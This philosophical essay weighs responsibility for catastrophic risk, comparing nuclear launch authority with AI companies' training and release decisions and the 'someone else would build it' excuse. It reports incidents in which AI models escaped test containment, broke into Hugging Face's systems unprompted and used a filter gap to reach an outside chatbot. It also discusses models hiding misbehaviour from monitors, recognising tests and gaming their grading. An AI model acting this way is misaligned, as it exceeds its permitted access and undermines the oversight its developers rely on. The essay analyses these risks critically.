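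William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina would therefore end the option to launch on warning and take land-based missiles off alert. Weaver gave Knight-Boyle two objections. The missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being turned off, and if both sides took their missiles off alert, a crisis could start a race to get them ready again, with an advantage for whoever finished first. The first is an engineering problem that new missiles might solve. The second is more serious, but it mostly applies to taking missiles off alert. A president could leave them on alert and still adopt a firm policy of waiting until an attack had landed.

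### Launching a war and maintaining the risk of one

A president who orders a strike on a city knows it will kill many people. Someone who helps to keep an arsenal ready imposes a risk that may never lead to deaths, and usually hopes it won't. Ordering the strike is far worse if nothing justifies it. But an arsenal can last for decades, so a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and a war would kill 100 million people (both numbers are again invented). A four-year presidential term would then carry about a 2% chance of war, or two million expected deaths. Over eighty years, the chance of war would be about a third.

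Blame for keeping the arsenal depends on how much risk it adds compared with the alternatives, not on the total of these deaths. If giving up the weapons would raise the chance of war to 1% a year, keeping them would save two million expected lives per term. The people responsible would then be like a surgeon whose dangerous operation is the patient's best chance. If the weapons add to the risk, those people are endangering others without that justification, even if no war happens.

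Deterrence complicates this further because it requires a threat to do something terrible. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to intend to retaliate, if this is the best way to prevent an attack, even though it would be wrong to do it. A president who maintained a credible threat for eight years and never used it might deserve praise. If the attack came anyway, the usefulness of the threat would not justify carrying it out. Weaver says that a strike killing seven million Russian civilians could be legal if it saved 170 million Americans, but adds that someone would have to show that it would do so. Retaliating after most of the enemy's missiles had taken off would probably save far fewer.

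An adversary who launched first would bear much of the blame for the resulting war, including for some of the deaths caused by a predictable response. The president of the attacked country would still be responsible for deciding whether and how to respond. In a false alarm, there is no attacker to blame. A president with six minutes and a convincing warning would be less blameworthy than one with a week, and more of the blame would belong to the people who had kept the deadline so short.

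Those people are spread across several institutions. Each president can issue new guidance on nuclear war or keep the old guidance. The defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn it into more detailed instructions, planners choose targets and lawyers check the plans. Other people have written almost everything in the book in the football before a president opens it. The National Security Archive describes how launching on warning became embedded in Pentagon policy, and how the Minuteman missiles stayed on high alert after the Cold War ended. Twenty-eight companies produce and maintain the weapons. This is the problem of many hands, although a president has far more power to change the policy than any planner or contractor.

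The leaders who can order a nuclear launch know the danger. On November 19, 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders jointly said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons had expired that February, and all three countries still keep large arsenals. Keeping them isn't necessarily reckless, since each leader can argue that disarming alone would be more dangerous. Officials who neglect cheap precautions, such as training advisers for the emergency conference, are easier to blame, because these precautions lower the risk of a mistake without weakening deterrence.

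Voters also contribute to the risk, because they elect the presidents who control the weapons and the legislators who fund them. In one poll, 61% of Americans said they were uncomfortable with sole authority, but few people choose a candidate for that reason. Voters also know little about the details. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) quoted a Pentagon official, Elbridge Colby, as saying that the department was increasing the nuclear options available to the president. The Senate had held a closed briefing that month, and according to Klippenstein neither Congress nor the media had mentioned Colby's disclosure. Voters can hardly be reckless about a policy they have never heard of, and one vote is no more likely to change it than one drive is to change the climate.

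The decision to launch is therefore highly concentrated, while responsibility for the ongoing risk extends to officials, legislators, rival governments and, to a small degree, voters. That responsibility is also spread over time, because fourteen presidents have commanded the American arsenal since 1945 and all but the first inherited it.

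## An AI company's decision to train or release a model

Unlike American presidents, who inherit a nuclear arsenal, an AI company chooses whether to train each new model. It later decides whether to release the model to customers. In between, its staff test the model and often use it in their own work. A released model could help a customer make a biological weapon. A misaligned model, which pursues something other than what its developers intended, could also do harm, and this danger begins before the company releases it.

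### Who signs off

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), staff test each new frontier model for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A Safety Advisory Group reads the results and judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A model with "High" capability would significantly increase an existing danger, while one with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger. The group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

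The advisers have little independence. The chief executive or the designated deputy appoints them for one-year terms, picks their chair and can decide without them. The board of directors is a stronger check because it can reverse a decision. Suppose the advisers recommend a release, the chief executive approves it and the board lets it stand. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the chief executive and the board as a body each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If the chief executive would have gone ahead whatever the advisers recommended, the advisers' degree is 1/2, because the chief executive's attitude would have to change before their advice could matter.

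OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, keeps this arrangement. It counts a harm as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. But it sets no maximum probability for such a harm, whereas Compton did name a figure, if Buck quoted him correctly. Staff weigh the harm's scale and probability against the safeguards and allow a safety margin, so the person who signs off is also deciding how much risk is acceptable.

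The 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the decision to train or release a model to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake who elect some of the directors. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework left the decision to committees. If a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, a corporate governance body had to find the safety argument adequate before general release. A committee makes it harder for outsiders to tell who approved a model.

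These arrangements keep changing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework because a model called Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Financial Times had reported that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

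On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added stronger safeguards and had launched the model by September 11 (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI can therefore release a model that reaches the highest threshold, but it must first decide that its safeguards are sufficient.

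### The pause of September 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests on models with some safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls isolating them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold.

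Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new rules OpenAI then brought in for stopping a training run. Monitoring software must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately. This lets people well below the chief executive stop something dangerous, whereas missile crews who refuse an order may be unable to prevent a launch.

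TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on September 20 a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

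OpenAI responded by suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). During the pause it postponed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

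An AI company can therefore halt the danger from its training runs by suspending them, as OpenAI did, whereas neither a driver nor Aramco can halt global warming.

It is less clear how much a company would sacrifice to stop. OpenAI ended the pause after eleven days, once it was satisfied with its own fixes. The pause began because the monitors had caught something, and a model that concealed its misbehaviour might not set off an alert. Fortune notes that the written reasoning developers can read doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had designed its training to reduce this problem.

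Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in August that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

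### A handful of companies

Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models available to the public. If each were responsible for a third of frontier development, the effective number of contributors would be 3. This is probably too low, because several other companies are not far behind. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the risks from AI agents inside frontier developers, four companies took part: those three and Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results. Suppose, with invented shares, that these four account for 20% each and ten smaller developers for 2% each. The effective number is then

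1 / (4 × 0.2² + 10 × 0.02²) = 1 / 0.164 ≈ 6.

A figure between 3 and 6 is close to the 2.5 for nuclear warheads and far below the roughly 80 for fossil fuel producers. The figure is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured each company's share of the risk. The developer with the best model may also be the most careful, and a competitor six months behind with poor security could be more dangerous.

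Counting companies also makes control look more widely shared than it is, because only one or two people at a company have to approve a model, even though thousands may work on it.

### What the leaders knew

The leaders of AI companies have described the danger of their own products in public. Exxon's managers, by contrast, read about global warming in an internal briefing while their industry told the public that the science was uncertain. Häggström recalls that in 2023 Altman repeatedly described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". The same year Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. In May that year, both men and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

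Their more recent warnings are about systems that already exist. In August 2026 Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios. By late September, Beaumont reported, he was warning that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards to control the most capable systems. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reported a November lecture in Toronto in which Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

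None of these warnings gives the probability that a particular model will cause a catastrophe. If Amodei's range covered the next 35 major releases and all of them were equally dangerous, each would carry a risk of between 0.3% and 0.8%, at least a thousand times Compton's reported limit for the Trinity test. But the releases are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Someone who expects most of the danger to come from later models can consistently believe that AI has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe and that the model they are about to release is safe, though they need evidence that this model is one of the safe ones.

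Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to provide such evidence. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outsider's summary, the report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to affect all of a model's behaviour unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It admits that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

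Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight, since they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication but made no redactions.

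METR's other reviews reach similar conclusions. In March, METR (2026) called the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, "very low but not negligible". It would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence does not exist when a company is deciding whether to release a model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), whose reviewers had much more access, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

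These reviews are a reasonably good defence of the models of mid-2026, but they are much less useful for defending later ones. A model that is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited becomes less safe as they improve.

### Häggström's argument

Häggström thinks the leading companies' rush to build more powerful AI is morally impermissible. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge, with a 1% risk of a fatal crash. You would refuse, but you wouldn't object if the risk were 10⁻³⁰, which is lower than the risk of crossing a street. There must be a limit to acceptable risk somewhere between those figures, and there must also be one for a new AI model.

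He first tries one in a million. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000,

which is a terrible price for a single product. But he doesn't treat the calculation as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether we should multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms. He also avoids relying on future generations, which would raise the expected number of deaths to 10 billion. He has come to see them as an impractical detour when AI threatens to kill people alive today.

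Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed a much higher limit in 2023. He used the term "Faust parameter" for the greatest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and set his own at 2%. He reasoned that humanity faces many other existential threats and AI might save us from some of them. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström doesn't give a number for his own limit, but he puts it far below the current risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages.

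He then warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to one release at a time. If Altman could accept a 2% risk for GPT-5, he could accept it again for GPT-6, and his competitors could accept it for their models. If each release has probability p of causing extinction, given that we survived the earlier ones, the chance of surviving n releases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance of survival is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, so extinction is more likely than not by the 35th release.

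This doesn't refute Aaronson, whose 2% was for continued AI development as a whole. Spread evenly over 35 releases, that 2% would allow a risk of only about 0.06% each. Executives who consider each model separately may find each risk tolerable and overlook how the risks add up, as a small yearly chance of nuclear war does over decades.

It also assumes that surviving one release is no evidence about the safety of the next. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all the companies' methods share a fatal flaw, and that such a flaw would cause a catastrophe at the first release. Surviving that release would then rule the flaw out, and the total risk would stay at 2% however many models followed. Surviving a real release is some evidence that later ones will be safe, but a new model may be dangerous because it can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

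Häggström concludes that before releasing a model, developers should have to show that the risk is small. He thinks their tests can't show this, for three reasons. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A clever model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether it is safe to run.

The first reason is not enough on its own, because it applies equally to aircraft. The second is more serious, and Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its own assessment. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had decided whether to release them, which supports the third reason. OpenAI has since accepted part of Häggström's conclusion. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any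 frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, but the company described that as an aspiration.

### Replies on probability, benefits and consent

Häggström agrees that there are no reliable estimates of these probabilities, and others can reasonably reject his own double-digit figure, which is a judgment. A developer might reply that the probabilities may be negligible, but an unknown probability is a reason to investigate, not a reason to assume that it is close to zero. If the true risk is 10⁻³⁰ and a developer has good grounds for thinking so, the developer is no more reckless than Bethe was at Trinity. But Bethe had a calculation showing that the bomb fell far short of the conditions for ignition. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model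 was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself and gathering resources, and that characterising the risks fully would take more research. Häggström compares this to the cautious ending of the Konopinski report.

The benefits of AI are a better defence. AI could speed up medical research and make many people richer, while the taxi driver would save five minutes. If AI prevented enough deaths, it might be worth a small risk of catastrophe. Some of these benefits would go to people who never buy anything from an AI company.

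However, the choice is usually between releasing a model now and releasing it after more checks. Suppose, very generously, that a new model would prevent 1% of all deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, so an eleven-day delay would result in about 19,000 more deaths, or just over two for every million people alive. Even on this assumption, the delay would be worthwhile if the extra checks reduced the probability of extinction by three in a million. Large benefits can justify building AI, but they are a weak reason to skip precautions that take a few weeks.

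The third reply concerns consent, which the taxi driver sought and Altman mostly did not. If everyone at risk had to agree, any one person could forbid a project that affects everyone. Häggström accepts this objection and concedes that a universal veto would halt technological progress. He cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that a procedure without a right to opt out shouldn't count as informed consent.

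Häggström's alternative is collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says we have nothing like this and cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like to slow down. In October 2026, OpenAI urged governments to establish "democratic governance" of frontier AI. An American election would still leave out most of the people at risk, as it does with nuclear weapons, but it would be a better source of permission than a decision by a chief executive whom almost none of them chose.

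### Checks from outside

Outside bodies have mostly inspected AI companies without controlling them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a programme, announced in November 2026, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Such assessors can find mistakes, and their reports make it much harder for an executive to claim ignorance. But under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group considers outside experts' advice alongside other information, and the group itself has only an advisory role.

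The US government has shown little interest in taking over the decision. A few days after OpenAI suspended training, President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China, Condon reported. He had agreed with China's president that week to share information about AI dangers. AI executives were due to meet Trump on September 29, the day after OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra. A commitment companies make at the White House may change what they do, but each company is free to break it unless a law or contract backs it up.

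On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

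If the nonprofits won, a judge could overrule the chief executives. The White House has declined to use that power, and METR has never had it. But the companies' warnings don't prove that any particular model is dangerous, and a law about unfair business practices seems an odd way to decide what risks humanity should run. Using the warnings as evidence could also lead executives to stop giving them. The public would then know less about the danger, even though the executives knew as much as before.

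*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's plan for common limits, each of which developers could exceed only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI has left open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the check. Siddiqui reported in September that Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rival companies. The companies are therefore asking for outside constraints that they could already partly impose on themselves, although each would then have to worry about its competitors.

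### The four parts of authorship

Each leading company accounts for perhaps a fifth to a third of frontier AI development. By comparison, Aramco accounts for about 4% of carbon dioxide emissions, and one Sunday drive for four parts in ten trillion. Users, investors and open-model developers also contribute to the risk from AI.

**Difference made** is the most uncertain of the four. Cancelling a training run removes any danger that run would have posed, just as cancelling the Trinity test would have done. But total global risk might fall by much less if a competitor then built a similar model.

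A chief executive has nearly complete control over whether to release a model, subject to the board, and can take weeks to decide, whereas a president facing a missile warning has minutes. The executive has less control over the model itself, as the failed shutdown in September showed. This is a reason to be more careful about starting a training run, because the company may be unable to stop the process it begins.

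AI leaders know what kind of catastrophe they are risking but not how likely it is. Exxon's scientists projected warming fairly accurately decades in advance, but AI companies have no comparable forecasts. They do have warnings from their own staff, reviews by outsiders and a series of incidents in which their models did things nobody had asked for.

An executive who has talked about human extinction in interviews is aware of the risk. Recklessness also requires that the risk be substantial and unjustifiable and that the executive disregard it. METR's reviews suggest that the risk from the models of mid-2026 was low, and a company that suspends training to repair its safeguards isn't simply disregarding the danger. So the executives who approved those models were probably not reckless about extinction. Someone who trains a far more capable model with the same methods would be harder to defend,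 because the main reason for thinking the previous model was safe would no longer apply.

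## The claim that someone else would build it anyway

One reason an executive might train a new model despite knowing it could be dangerous is that a competitor will otherwise train something similar. If that is true, the company would lose a great deal by refusing, and the world might be no safer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a careful version of this excuse. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but adds that this had not yet happened. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive says that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 people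 at leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no lab could risk slowing down alone.

Oil companies make the same argument about oil. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut the emissions from its business and its products by 45% by 2030, rejecting Shell's argument that other companies would supply whatever it stopped selling. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024, partly because Shell could have complied by no longer trading in other producers' fuel. Competitors would have taken over that trade, leaving emissions unchanged.

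People who use this excuse may mean any of three things:

- If we stop, a rival will create the same danger, so stopping changes nothing.
- If we stop, the danger will grow, because our rivals are less careful.
- We would stop if everyone else did, but we can't do it alone.

A company can't consistently claim both that its rivals would create the same danger and that they would create a greater one. Even a company that correctly says stopping alone would achieve nothing might refuse to stop along with everyone else.

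### Five labs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs are building similar models and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If one lab quits and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, this reduction would save almost 150 million lives in expectation, so the existence of rivals doesn't by itself make quitting pointless.

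Quitting becomes pointless only if it makes the rivals more dangerous. It might, because they could hire the lab's engineers, win its customers and stop following any good example it had set. If their risk rose to 2.4% each, the total risk would be 9.3%, and quitting would still help slightly. At about 2.5% each the benefit would disappear, and beyond that quitting would make the world more dangerous. With n labs that pose equal, small risks, the break-even point comes when each remaining lab's risk rises by a factor of about n/(n − 1). That is a 25% increase for five labs but only about 5% for twenty, so the excuse is easier to believe when there are many rivals.

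If one lab stops building frontier AI, the total danger stays the same only if the remaining labs add almost exactly as much as that lab removes, which is unlikely. Even in the oil market, where one producer's barrel is much like another's, other producers usually replace only part of a lost supplier's output, because the loss raises the price and people buy a little less.

The claim that someone else would build it anyway is a better defence for a careful lab than for a careless one. Suppose one lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and four others have a 3% chance each. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 12.4%. If the careful lab quits, each remaining lab's risk has to rise only from 3% to about 3.24% to cancel out the benefit. The careful lab might also make its rivals safer by publishing its safety research, which would give it a further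 reason to stay.

But the company's presence might be making the other labs more dangerous. Labs race partly because other labs are racing, so removing one of five could relieve some of the pressure. If the risk from each of the others fell from 2% to 1.8% in the original example, the total after one lab quit would be 7.0%, lower than if they had not reacted. Nobody has measured how rivals would respond, so a company that assumes they would get worse without it is relying on a guess that serves its own interests.

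The example also assumes that the labs' risks are independent. If the whole 2% came from a possible flaw in a method they all share, the total risk would be 2% with five labs and still 2% with four. One lab's departure would at most delay the catastrophe, although a delay of six months might be long enough for someone to find the flaw. (Budolfson's claim that other emitters would cross any climate threshold at the same moment leaves no room for such a delay.)

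### Two assassins

When the actions of several labs would each be enough to cause the same disaster, the disaster is overdetermined. In the traditional example, two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each assassin can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would be to blame for the murder.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility avoids this result. It is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other changes needed before an agent's act is decisive. One assassin would have to hold his fire before the other's shot mattered, so k is 1 and each has a degree of 1/2. If five labs release models with the same fatal flaw, four would have to hold theirs back before the fifth's release was decisive, so each has a degree of 1/5. The degree rises to 1/2 if only two labs release such models, and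 to 1 if only one does, the same as for a president who orders a nuclear strike.

AI companies usually make the slightly different claim that a rival would build the model later if they didn't build it now. The rival is more like a second assassin who would have fired only if the first had missed. Under Chockler and Halpern's full definition, we can hold fixed the fact that the second assassin didn't fire, so the first assassin's degree of responsibility is 1. Similarly, if one company's model causes a disaster, that model is no less the cause because a competitor had planned to release a similar one later.

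This argument answers the claim that stopping changes nothing, at least as a complete excuse, but not the claim that stopping would make things worse. A careful developer who replaces a careless one may make everyone safer, while an assassin who replaces another assassin does not help the victim.

### The most optimistic lab

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why someone else often would go ahead. They consider groups in which each member can do something that affects everybody and has to judge whether it is a good idea. Even if all of them mean well, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act.

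Suppose five labs have each built a model that is too dangerous to release. Each lab tests its own model and has a 10% chance of mistakenly concluding that it is safe. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one lab releases its model is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If twenty labs each had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a model, and any one of them could release it alone, the chance of a mistaken release would be 88%. If a release needed the agreement of three labs out of five, each with the same 10% chance of error, the chance of a mistaken release would be less than 1%.

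Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give more weight to what the rest of the group thinks, for example by acting only if most of the others would. A lab that is alone in thinking a model safe should suspect that it is mistaken. It may be true in this case that someone else would release the model, but that is also a reason for caution, because whoever would release it has probably misjudged the danger most badly.

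Voting helps less if the labs share their methods, since they may all make the same mistake. Voting can also delay a useful product if three of five labs are too cautious.

The unilateralist's curse gives a lab a reason not to release a model alone but no comparable reason not to pause alone, even though people call both "unilateral". A lab that releases a dangerous model imposes the risk on everyone, but one overcautious lab can't impose a pause on the world because its rivals are free to continue.

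### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who opposes chemical and biological weapons but needs work. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, and if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams agreed that taking the job might lead to better results, but thought that deciding on that basis ignored George's special responsibility for what he himself does.

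Joe Carlsmith faced a somewhat similar choice in November 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says that frontier AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He denies that medical and economic benefits currently justify building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway.

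Carlsmith still thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even though it intensifies the race. A frontier company can do alignment research on the most capable models, show the public how they misbehave and support regulation with unusual credibility. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but admits that the comparison is difficult because it means imagining what all of the company's staff would be doing instead.

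His second argument is that joining Anthropic could be right even if the company does more harm than good. An employee usually strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, but some employees do enough good in their own jobs to outweigh this. The argument might justify a safety researcher's job, but it can't justify the company, because harmless departments don't excuse a company whose overall effect is harmful.

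Carlsmith also considers the objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. He replies that some developers say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does, so they wouldn't hold back even if Anthropic did. This is a good reply if those developers mean what they say, but it is weaker in the case of developers who have since called for a slowdown.

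One reader called the post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and complained that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, campaigning for an international treaty to restrain all the companies. Another answered that Carlsmith disagreed about how strong the objections were. Carlsmith does discuss people who push for restraint from outside, and replies that companies can also help by sharing evidence of danger. But he declines to explain how he compared the job with his other options, so the complaint is partly fair. The fact that Anthropic would build Claude without him doesn't justify taking the job if he could have done more good as a diplomat.

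A bigger difficulty is that a careful company may not stay careful when that becomes expensive. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of any case for the company that depends on its making crippling commercial sacrifices. The defence is therefore weakest when a careful lab would have to give up a fortune to act differently from a careless one, which is also when the defence matters most.

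### Anthropic's promise to pause

Three months after Carlsmith's post, Anthropic gave up a promise of this kind. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 contains no such commitment. Semafor quotes an executive explaining that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

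In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three more detailed reasons:

- Tests had not shown clearly whether models were dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
- Governments had done little about safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
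- Some of the safeguards that future models would need might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

The ambiguous tests explain why Anthropic found it hard to convince other people, but they are a poor reason for dropping a promise to pause. When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, more caution usually makes sense, and Anthropic says it added safeguards in such cases. The impossibility of the safeguards is also an awkward reason, because the purpose of the old policy was to make a company stop if it couldn't make its models secure. This impossibility shows that the promise might have become very hard to keep, but it justifies dropping the promise only if a pause would also have done little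 good because of what rivals would do.

Anthropic's experience suggests that rivals respond to what it does. The company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that the ideas behind these frameworks helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. If rivals can copy a voluntary policy, they can also copy its removal. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't make. He also reports that many outsiders think the company broke its word. In Anthropic's favour, it announced the change openly and before reaching the capability levels that worried it most.

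The February policy still commits Anthropic to delaying development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument, and Anthropic must delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

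These commitments fit the claim that a company would stop if others did, and they are better than nothing. But one careless competitor is enough to cancel the obligation to match the others. If Anthropic had four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of making a strong safety argument, all four would do so only 41% of the time. The commitment to use a lead for safety also depends on having one, and *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) predicts that Anthropic's lead will be shorter than a month.

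### Racing for a lead

Some people conclude that careful companies should race harder, so that they have a longer lead to use. The blogger Scott Alexander defends such a plan in *Against SURA* ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), the plan is for the careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, and use the time to make one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. Alexander would prefer a global pause, as *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) acknowledges, and he proposes the race in case the world doesn't agree to one.

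Vitalik objects that everyone in a race believes this. He borrows a test from Alexander's earlier writing, that we should prefer methods that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Honest debate passes because the side that is right has an advantage. Racing to build powerful AI because "we are the good guys" fails, since a company that is wrong about its own virtue can race just as fast. If all five labs in the example believed they were the most careful, at least four would be mistaken, and all five would speed up.

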